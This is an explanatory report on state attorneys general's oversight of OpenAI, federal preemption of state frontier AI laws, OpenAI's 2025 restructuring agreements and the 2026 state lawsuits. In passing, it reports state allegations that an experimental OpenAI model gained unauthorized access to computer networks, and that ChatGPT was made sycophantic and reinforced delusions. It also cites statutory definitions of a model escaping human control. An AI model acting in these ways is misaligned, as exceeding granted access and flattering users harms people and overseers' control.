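# OpenAI on state attorneys general and federal preemption of state AI law

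## What can a state attorney general do to OpenAI, and what would federal preemption change?

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. That nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has its headquarters and charitable assets in California and controls a for-profit business, OpenAI Group PBC.

Every US state has an attorney general (AG), the state's chief legal officer, who can investigate and sue companies and supervises charities. OpenAI answers to these officials as a charity, as the seller of a consumer product, and as a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models). Since 2025, Congress and the White House have debated whether federal law should displace state law on AI (federal preemption), and OpenAI has taken public positions on this. How much power an AG would lose depends on which of OpenAI's three roles the federal law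 covers and how Congress words it.

### Charity supervision

California's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act makes the state's attorney general responsible for supervising charitable trusts, holding charities to their articles of incorporation and protecting their assets. The Act applies to OpenAI even though it is incorporated in Delaware. The California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI signed an agreement on 27 October 2025 (the California memorandum, described in the next section) in which they agreed that the Act covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California, including OpenAI's. The attorney general can investigate whether such a charity is carrying out its purposes and can go to court to make it do so.

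Delaware's attorney general (AG) has a role because OpenAI incorporated there. Under Delaware law, the AG represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors when they stray from its purpose, so the state gives the AG that power.

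A state attorney general's power to supervise charities affects OpenAI's structure more than its finances. It concerns who controls the business, what happens to the charity's assets, and whether the directors are following the mission. The power depends on OpenAI's nonprofit form and doesn't extend to a rival developer with no nonprofit above it.

### Consumer protection

States also have general laws against unfair or deceptive business practices, which can apply to AI without mentioning it. An AG who suspects that a company misled customers about a product's safety can demand documents, then ask a court for an injunction, restitution to customers and civil penalties. California's Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation. A product with millions of users can produce a great many violations, and at the maximum penalty, 400 of them would equal the $1 million maximum in the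 AI statutes below.

New York recently widened its version. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a change on 19 December 2025 that extends the AG's authority to unfair and abusive acts, according to *Governor Hochul Signs New York FAIR Business Practices Act*, a note by the law firm Hinshaw & Culbertson. The AG can also sue businesses outside New York over acts that affect New Yorkers, according to the firm's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment*. This matters for OpenAI because it is based in San Francisco.

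A coalition of states subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June 2026, and several states sued it that year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) reported that the subpoena arrived while the White House and Congress were negotiating a deal that could override some state AI laws in return for support on child online safety legislation.

### State laws on frontier AI

Three states have passed safety laws aimed at frontier developers: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). California's came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

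The other two states copied much of its text. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and place their heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from human control.

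Under the statutory text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must write and publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must then follow that framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, and report critical safety incidents. The AG can seek penalties if the company fails to publish or report, makes misleading statements about its safety practices, or departs from its own framework. None of the three laws forbids the release of a dangerous model as such, and the state enforces safety rules that the company largely sets for itself.

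| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Where reports go | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and the AG |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year, from 2028 |
| Who sues for the main penalties | AG only | AG only | AG only |
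| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |

In all three states the deadline shrinks to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

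Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* records that the late rewrite cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to the present figures. New York kept something close to a standing regulator, which California lacks. Under the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the new office and pay its running costs, and the office can write further rules.

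Illinois went further on verification. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), or on 7 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The enrolled text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires an annual audit by a firm that has no financial interest in the developer and whose fee does not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and must send the redacted copy to the AG.

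Illinois's law and California's SB 53 both require an anonymous internal channel for whistleblowers, with monthly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents this as an advance on California. New York's law, unlike the other two, has no whistleblower provisions.

The penalties are small, since a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer large enough to face it. An AG gains more from the information these laws require. Companies must put their safety commitments in writing, so the AG can check whether they keep them, and must report serious incidents.

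The laws also let developers satisfy state requirements by meeting a federal standard, which is called deemed compliance. California and New York may designate a federal standard for incident reporting that is at least substantially equivalent to theirs, and a developer that meets it then counts as having met the state's reporting rule. Illinois offers deemed compliance for the whole Act, but only if the federal standard also requires comparable independent audits. In each state, a company that chooses this route and then fails to meet the federal standard has violated state law, so the AG can still sue, a power that preemption would remove.

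### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over conflicting state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019), a primer written for Congress, distinguishes express preemption from preemption that courts infer. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation contains a clause naming the state laws it displaces. Courts infer field preemption when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that states have no room to regulate, as in nuclear safety. They infer conflict preemption when a company cannot obey both the federal and the state law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve.

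These forms can overlap. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that the preemption clause in a federal car safety statute did not cover injury suits under state common law. The Court still barred the suits because they conflicted with the purposes of the federal rules.

An executive order does not fit any of these categories. It is an instruction to federal officials, not a statute. As Bullock explains in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025), the president generally cannot cancel state laws by decree. Sehgal notes in *AI Executive Order Presentation* (2026) that a federal regulation can preempt state law. But an agency needs authority from Congress to issue one.

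Congress has so far declined to preempt state AI laws. Senator Ted Cruz proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them as part of the 2025 budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. Lawmakers then left similar language out of the annual defense bill, and the administration turned to executive action, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026). Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* (2025) reported that Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn had also fought the moratorium, though she offered to work with the president on a federal framework.

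President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025. The order called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. It set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to list the most onerous ones. States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws, and asked White House advisers to draft a bill for Congress. It said the bill should not preempt state laws on child safety, among other subjects.

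Bullock doubted that the lawsuits would get far. The leading theory was that state AI laws burden interstate commerce, but in 2023 the Supreme Court had largely confined such claims to laws that deliberately favor in-state businesses. Bullock thought the funding threat was more likely to change what states do, especially smaller and poorer ones. A leaked draft of the order had criticized SB 53 by name, but the signed version did not, so Bullock now considered the law a "merely probable" target rather than a virtually certain one.

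The order has not stopped states from regulating AI. New York finished its law three months after the signing, and Illinois passed one after seven months. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI by June 2026. Still, the federal government is putting pressure on them. A July 2026 proposal singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, though Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) pointed out that Colorado had already repealed it. In August the Justice Department filed in support of xAI, Elon Musk's company, in its challenge to Minnesota's ban on software that makes fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

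If the state frontier laws stopped applying tomorrow, no federal body would be ready to enforce equivalent rules. The closest is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers, and works on standards for such testing. It cannot fine a company, sue it or block a release.

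### A worked example

Suppose OpenAI's published framework promises a biological weapons test before every major release, but the company releases a model without running the test and tells customers that the model passed. California's AG could sue OpenAI under SB 53 for departing from its framework and for making a false statement. The AG could also sue for deception under the Unfair Competition Law and, as charity supervisor, ask whether the nonprofit's directors had neglected their mission.

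A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 contains a narrow preemption clause that would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported. If Congress passed such a clause, the SB 53 case would almost certainly end, and SB 53 itself has a provision withdrawing it wherever federal law preempts it. The deception suit should survive because it rests on a law that applies to companies in any industry. Charity supervision should also survive because it depends on OpenAI's legal structure rather than its products. However, the AG might find the missed test harder to discover without the state's reporting duties, which the House draft would replace with federal disclosure duties.

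A broader clause could also block the deception suit. The Airline Deregulation Act bars state laws "related to" airline prices, routes and services. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court ruled that the Act stopped state AGs from using their consumer protection laws to police fare advertising. Three years later, in *American Airlines v. Wolens*, the Court rejected customers' consumer fraud claims over a frequent-flyer program but let their contract claims proceed, because the airline had taken on those obligations itself. If Congress preempted every state law "related to" AI models, a deception suit over a model's safety would be at serious risk of dismissal. The California memorandum would probably be less vulnerable, since OpenAI agreed to it.

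Even under the narrow clause, OpenAI could cite *Geier* to argue that a state verdict on its safety statements obstructs the federal disclosure scheme. Congress can reduce the risk that this argument succeeds by adding a savings clause, which preserves named kinds of state law. But a savings clause may not remove the risk entirely. The car safety statute in *Geier* had one for common-law suits, and the Court still held that federal law preempted the suit.

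## What has OpenAI said and conceded to state attorneys general?

OpenAI has conceded most to the two attorneys general (AGs) who could have gone to court to block its restructuring. After talks in 2025 with California's Rob Bonta and Delaware's Kathy Jennings, it dropped a plan to free its business from nonprofit control and accepted lasting supervision by both. It has conceded much less to the AGs who have investigated and sued it over ChatGPT since June 2026. OpenAI has promised to work with them but tried to move the first state lawsuit into federal court.

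### How the restructuring plan changed

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would have kept a minority stake and funded charitable work in health care, education and science. Jennings had begun a review that October, when news of the plan emerged. The Markup (2025) reported that Bonta asked the company how it planned to transfer assets out of its charity. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect those assets.

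OpenAI (2025) announced on 5 May, in *Evolving OpenAI's structure*, that the nonprofit would control the new corporation after all and own a large share of it. Board chair Bret Taylor wrote that the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and "engaging in constructive dialogue" with the two AGs' offices. The Delaware Department of Justice later described a more active role for the AGs, writing that the change followed "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. The accounts are compatible, but Delaware's better explains why OpenAI gave up a structure it had defended five months earlier.

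Ten days after the reversal, OpenAI's lawyers answered the April petition. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to invest under the old structure, and that others had made their funding conditional on changing it. The petition had also raised the question of how much authority Bonta had over a Delaware nonprofit. The lawyers declined to argue the point while the company was in "productive cooperation" with both offices, which left OpenAI free to object later. In October, OpenAI largely gave up that objection by accepting California's jurisdiction in the memorandum.

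Child safety became part of the talks in September. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, had alleged in an August lawsuit that ChatGPT coached him on suicide. On 5 September, after meeting OpenAI's lawyers in Wilmington, the two AGs sent the company a letter about their "serious concerns" for children and teens, according to Associated Press' *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety* (2025). They called the recent deaths "unacceptable" and wrote that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission", as quoted by the newsletter Obsolete. The AGs were using their authority over charities to press a consumer safety complaint while OpenAI still needed them not to oppose its restructuring.

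OpenAI published its next post on the restructuring six days later. In *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, Taylor (2025) committed to "acting with urgency" to make the company's tools safe for everyone, but he did not mention the letter. He also wrote that the new corporation's charter would require the mission to guide safety decisions, and he put the nonprofit's planned stake at more than $100 billion.

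The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) wrote that OpenAI had made "several changes as a result of those discussions" with the AGs, and that the company and the public were "better for them". The post does not list the changes, but it is OpenAI's plainest acknowledgment that the AGs altered its plans. Jennings called the process "a long and intensive negotiation".

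Chief executive Sam Altman wrote the same day that he had told Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave California if the state sued. But Obsolete pointed out that executives had told the Wall Street Journal the company might leave if it did not get its way.

### What OpenAI agreed to

In a memorandum signed with OpenAI, California Attorney General Bonta conditionally agreed not to object to the company's restructuring. The main conditions concern control of the business and safety decisions.

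The nonprofit alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, and it can remove them. The corporation also needs the nonprofit's written approval to sell itself or change its mission. These rights come with the nonprofit's Class N shares and last only as long as it holds those shares. The nonprofit's board may give them up. Bonta cannot veto that decision, though it would probably count as a change of control, which requires advance notice to him.

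On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. On other matters, Delaware law requires the directors to balance the mission against the interests of stockholders and other affected people.

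The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can demand safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair cannot sit on the corporation's board but can attend its meetings as an observer. The first chair is Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

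The promise on young users, in paragraph 12, is much weaker. OpenAI "will continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", but the paragraph specifies no measure, test or date, so an AG would struggle to prove a breach.

Other terms give Bonta's office regular information about the company:

| When | What OpenAI owes |
|---|---|
| Every quarter | Senior managers of the corporation available to meet the AG's office |
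| Twice a year | Members of the nonprofit board's Mission & Strategy Committee available to meet it |
| At least once a year | A public report on progress toward the mission |
| 21 days before the nonprofit consents | Written notice of a change of control, a change to the corporation's mission, a cut in the nonprofit's Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California |
| Before any material change to the Safety and Security Committee's authority | Notice, with no fixed period |

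Bonta can hire experts to review a change that requires 21 days' notice, and the nonprofit must pay their reasonable costs. The memorandum gives him no power to forbid the change, so if he objects, he has to go to court. The Superior Court in San Francisco hears disputes. The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

Bonta also kept his other powers. Paragraph 23 preserves both sides' rights in any other litigation. In paragraph 28, he states that he is relying on the accuracy of OpenAI's information and waives none of his rights. He can therefore still sue over ChatGPT under consumer protection law. OpenAI could not safely rely on his promise not to object if it gave him materially false information about the restructuring.

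Jennings issued a separate statement of no objection on 28 October. Its terms are close to California's, including the mission-only rule, the committee's power to halt releases and the advance notice of governance changes. The promise to keep both headquarters in California seems to be only in Bonta's version. Jennings also hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to check that the nonprofit was getting a fair deal.

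Both states required the corporation to adopt the OpenAI Charter, an older statement of principles. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to help that rival instead. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) quotes a lawyer in Jennings's office calling the charter "one of the key concessions". But the coalition doubted that the promise to help a rival legally binds the company, because the certificate of incorporation does not contain it.

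### Criticism of the deal

Not For Private Gain, a coalition that includes former OpenAI employee Page Hedley, had urged the AGs to block the restructuring. It called the result a "substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan but "inherently contrary" to OpenAI's charitable mission. It welcomed the safety terms most. It also expected the AGs to supervise OpenAI more actively, because the company must now meet with them and send them reports, even though the nonprofit they oversee has less control of the business.

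The coalition's main worry was that nearly the same people sit on both boards. *Our structure*, a page on OpenAI's website, listed eight nonprofit directors in June 2026, and all except Kolter also served on the corporation's board. The nonprofit can remove the corporation's directors, but most of the directors voting would be voting on their own seats. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

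The page defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance". A separate board might indeed know too little about the business to supervise it well, but the same argument would justify having no separate board at all. The AGs accepted the argument only in part, requiring a second nonprofit-only director within a year and annual training for those who serve on both boards.

Not For Private Gain also expressed disappointment that the mission-only rule covers only safety and security, leaving out areas such as lobbying. When OpenAI decides whether to support federal preemption, its directors may weigh the company's commercial interests alongside the mission.

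Other critics doubted that the nonprofit would use its powers at all. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the business. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, was more hopeful in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), expecting the safety committee to play a "pretty active role", depending on who sits on it and how close they are to OpenAI. OpenAI did not answer CalMatters' questions about protecting the nonprofit's independence.

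Critics also disputed the financial terms. The nonprofit received 26% of the corporation, worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. In return, it gave up its claim to all profits above the caps OpenAI placed on investors' returns in 2019. Obsolete argued that those profits would be worth far more than the new stake if OpenAI succeeds on the scale it predicts. The coalition feared that the share-price target would tempt the nonprofit to favor speed over caution when deciding whether to release a model.

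Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a rival developer, was already suing OpenAI over the restructuring. His lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the AGs "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). "Hastily" is hard to reconcile with a Delaware review that lasted more than a year. Toberoff had a better point about the deal's reach, since two AGs' promise not to object does not settle anyone else's claims. Tong reported in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* that Bonta's office had declined to join the suit that April because it did not see how the suit served California's public interest.

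### Deadlines and the planned share listing

OpenAI had until 28 October 2026 to appoint a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. In June 2026, its structure page still described this as a future step. The first annual report on the mission was due by about the same date, if the year runs from the restructuring.

OpenAI also filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public, at a valuation of $852 billion. Going public is not among the changes for which the memorandum requires 21 days' notice, so OpenAI would owe Bonta notice only if the offering came with one of those changes, for example if investors asked for weaker nonprofit rights. He could still raise the offering at the regular meetings.

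### Investigations and lawsuits over ChatGPT

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, on 1 June 2026. The state alleges that the company "knowingly released and aggressively marketed" ChatGPT, including to children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). The suit names the business, the OpenAI Foundation and Altman personally. Its ten counts include deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance, and it seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Florida also wants the court to stop OpenAI from describing ChatGPT as safe and from collecting minors' data without parental consent, according to EPIC, a privacy group.

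OpenAI first responded to Florida's lawsuit by moving it from state to federal court on 2 July, which a defendant can do if the case depends on federal law. It argued that one count depends on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, the federal law on collecting data from children under 13, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. Florida had brought that count under its own consumer law, using the federal rules as the standard, and called the move "preposterous". A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September, according to Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026).

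OpenAI was arguing about which court should hear the case, not that federal law bars it. A preemption defense ordinarily cannot move a case to federal court, so OpenAI may still raise one before the state judge. The children's privacy act has a clause that blocks inconsistent state liability, but in *Jones v. Google* (2022), a federal appeals court held that the clause does not block state claims that enforce the same duties. That court's rulings don't bind Florida judges, but even if OpenAI persuaded a Florida judge that the clause applies, that would affect only one of the ten counts.

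OpenAI has revealed more of its defenses in private lawsuits. It asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Neither argument relies on federal preemption, but the second could also help OpenAI against Florida, because the state's suit includes a strict liability claim, which usually requires a defective product.

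On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). Uthmeier said he sought it because OpenAI had admitted it could not regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). If the judge granted the injunction, one state court would be setting conditions on what a California company may train, which goes further than any of the three state frontier laws.

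The June subpoena is part of a wider investigation by 42 AGs. New York's AG served it days after OpenAI confidentially filed for the share sale. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026), the subpoena calls for records on advertising, user engagement, health data, minors and seniors, and sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its users. A spokesperson replied that the company takes the concerns "seriously" and intends to "engage constructively", according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026).

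AGs have also begun to ask about risks beyond harm to users. Fifteen states demanded transparency from OpenAI over a security breach in July 2026. They allege that an experimental OpenAI model gained unauthorized access to several computer networks, ending in a days-long breach involving the AI company Hugging Face, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

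On 14 October 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts: Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. All except Arizona have Republican AGs. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Iowa's AG, Brenna Bird, accused the company of "hurting kids" and "lying to Iowans".

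The states are suing under their consumer protection laws and want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

Suits like these can cost far more than the fines in the frontier laws. New Mexico won a $375 million jury penalty against Meta in a state-law case and then, in August 2026, an order for another $567 million to address a public nuisance, according to Tom's Hardware.

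In a statement responding to the eight suits, OpenAI pointed to "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, but conceded that "no system can be perfect". It had launched ChatGPT for Teens, with tighter guardrails, in August. In the statement, OpenAI neither challenged the states' authority to sue nor invoked federal law, and it committed to working with states on "pragmatic AI policies that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company".

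## What did OpenAI ask of the White House and Governor Newsom in 2025?

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to protect companies from state rules on frontier model security if they worked voluntarily with federal agencies. In August, it asked Governor Gavin Newsom to treat developers as meeting California's rules once they had signed a federal safety agreement or the EU Code of Practice, a voluntary code for showing compliance with the EU's AI Act. Congress didn't act on the first request, and California accepted only a narrow version of the second. Both requests followed from OpenAI's view that the federal government should regulate frontier models. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill, for the same reason in August 2024, and Newsom later vetoed it.

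### The letter against SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have imposed security requirements and legal liability on developers of the largest models. In a letter of 21 August 2024 to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, OpenAI (2024) supported the goal of safe development but argued that only federal policy should shape the rules. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were national security matters that federal agencies had the expertise to manage, and that states competing for the same few specialists would spread that expertise too thin. He raised this objection to provisions including the state attorney general's enforcement role.

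Kwon left states a role in addressing bias in hiring, deepfakes, and infrastructure such as data centers and power plants. The next day, former OpenAI employees warned Newsom and legislative leaders in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024) that companies racing to build artificial general intelligence could create systems capable of unprecedented cyberattacks or of helping to make biological weapons. OpenAI was worried about similar dangers, but Kwon wanted to wait for the federal government to act.

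### The exchange offered to the White House

On 13 March 2025, OpenAI responded to a White House request for ideas on a national AI Action Plan. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, put preemption first among five sets of proposals. Lehane (2025) proposed a "purely voluntary" partnership between AI companies and the federal government, overseen by the Commerce Department.

Under Lehane's proposal, companies would tell the government about AI risks and new capabilities and could test models on site at federal agencies. In return, they would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to federal contracts, protection for information they shared, and relief from liability. That relief included preemption of state rules "that focus on frontier model security", and Lehane gave SB 1047 as an example. A company that didn't take part would still face state law. Lehane set no minimum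 on how much a participant had to share and no penalty for sharing too little.

He acknowledged in a footnote that preempting state laws "will require an act of Congress". That December, as President Trump prepared an executive order against state AI laws, the National Law Review suggested that the footnote might have undermined the order's legal basis. The signed order doesn't really contradict the footnote, since it told officials to sue states and draft a bill for Congress.

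Lehane offered companies relief from the "781 and counting" AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year. Within days, the firm MultiState had counted 893, according to Nguyen's (2025) article for The Verge, *What does OpenAI really want from Trump?* These proposed laws covered subjects as different as fake intimate images and AI searches of school libraries. Citing 781 bills made the preemption clause sound much broader than it was, since the clause would probably not have affected most of them.

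Lehane also argued that state laws help China. States can enforce them more easily against American companies than Chinese ones, so the laws could burden only the American companies. That is true, but a federal safety law would have the same problem. The argument supports light rules at every level of government more than it supports federal rules over state ones.

Dean Ball, then at the libertarian Mercatus Center, told Nguyen that the preemption proposal "confuses me a little bit". Nguyen pointed out that OpenAI had offered no national framework to replace the state laws. *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* (Meyer, 2025) also noted that the partnership would not set rules. The objection is strong because Lehane wanted the government to coordinate technical standards for testing and safeguarding models but did not propose making them mandatory. Ball later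 advised the White House science office, and in June 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI to work on frontier policy and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026).

The lawyer Oliver Roberts argued for preemption in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025). He wrote that companies could face 50 different safety standards, each with its own reporting rules and agency, and that states were ill-equipped to regulate a technology tied to national security. He expected a preemption law to be hard to draft because Congress would have to define AI and decide which state rules to displace. One option he described was to preempt only rules on training, testing and deploying frontier models, which is close to what Lehane wanted. Roberts acknowledged that Congress might do this without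 setting any federal standards.

The AI Action Plan endorsed a more limited version of preemption in July 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The same month, the Senate rejected Senator Ted Cruz's moratorium on state AI laws. LawAI, a legal research group, wrote that the moratorium would have removed nearly all state regulation aimed at AI and "replaced it with nothing". OpenAI's proposal was narrower, and companies would have cooperated in exchange, but it would have left much the same gap in regulation for frontier models.

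### Altman's testimony

At a Senate hearing on competition with China on 8 May 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis asked Altman what effect a patchwork of state rules would have. He replied that it was "very difficult to imagine" how OpenAI could comply with 50 different sets of regulation, according to the official record, *Senate Hearing 119-143*. He wanted a single, light-touch federal framework.

Cruz asked the witnesses whether they would support a ten-year "learning period" on comprehensive state AI regulation, or some other form of preemption. Altman said he wasn't sure what a learning period meant, but said a single light-touch federal approach "sounds great to me". He therefore endorsed federal preemption in general terms, but not the moratorium that Cruz later put forward.

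Altman also told Cruz that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". When Senator Brian Schatz asked if self-regulation was sufficient, Altman said no, and added that "some policy is good" but could easily go too far. He preferred to let the industry work out standards before a government body adopted them, and his answers as a whole implied that states should wait for Congress to act.

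### The letter to Newsom

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts on frontier models. Wiener then wrote SB 53, which turned voluntary safety commitments by OpenAI and its rivals into legal duties, as his office explained in a California State Senate press release. The bill was still before the legislature, and OpenAI was negotiating its restructuring with California's AG, when Lehane wrote to Newsom on 11 August 2025. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) never named SB 53, but granting his requests would have removed most of the bill's force.

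OpenAI mainly asked for a broader kind of deemed compliance than SB 53 now allows. Lehane asked California to consider frontier developers compliant either "when they sign onto" a parallel framework like the EU Code or when they enter a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI would have qualified immediately, because it had announced a week earlier that it would sign the Code and it already worked with CAISI, the federal testing center.

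The federal option was the weaker of the two. Lehane said OpenAI's commitment to CAISI concerned tests of capabilities that bear on national security. Such an agreement need not require a company to publish a safety framework, report incidents to the state or protect whistleblowers, so a developer could have avoided all those duties without taking on equivalent ones elsewhere.

### If a developer signs the Code and then breaks it

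Under Lehane's wording, a developer qualifies for the exemption by signing the EU Code. He did not say that the developer must follow the Code, or that it would lose the exemption by breaking it. This leaves open whether a developer would stay exempt if it signed, released a model without the risk assessment it had promised, and then failed to report a serious incident.

Read literally, this would leave California's AG unable to sue under the state's frontier law for the missing assessment or the unreported incident. The European Commission could pursue the developer under the AI Act, but its power to fine developers of general-purpose models was not due to begin until August 2026. The AG could still sue for deception under California's general consumer law if the developer had told customers that it followed the Code. Without such a claim, he might have no case until the model harmed someone.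 If the developer were OpenAI, he would also keep his powers over charities.

Lehane was writing a policy letter rather than a statute, and legislators could have closed the largest gap by making the exemption depend on complying with the Code. California would still have needed European regulators to report breaches to it, or its own staff to judge whether a company was complying.

In February 2026, the watchdog group the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had failed to follow its own safety framework when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI had classed as high-risk for cybersecurity, according to Fortune (2026). SB 53 lets California's attorney general sue if the allegation is true, whereas under Lehane's formula OpenAI's signature would have been enough to count as compliance.

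### Arguments for and against the proposal

The best argument for deemed compliance is that it avoids duplicate work. A developer that assesses the same risks and reports the same incidents to several governments spends time on paperwork that may not make its models any safer, and specialists who understand these risks are scarce. A federal body can also share classified information with a company in a way California can't. The proposal would also have given companies a reason to accept federal testing, which no law required. *California governor signs landmark AI safety law* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic, a rival developer that backed SB 53, agreed that federal standards were important to prevent a patchwork of state laws.

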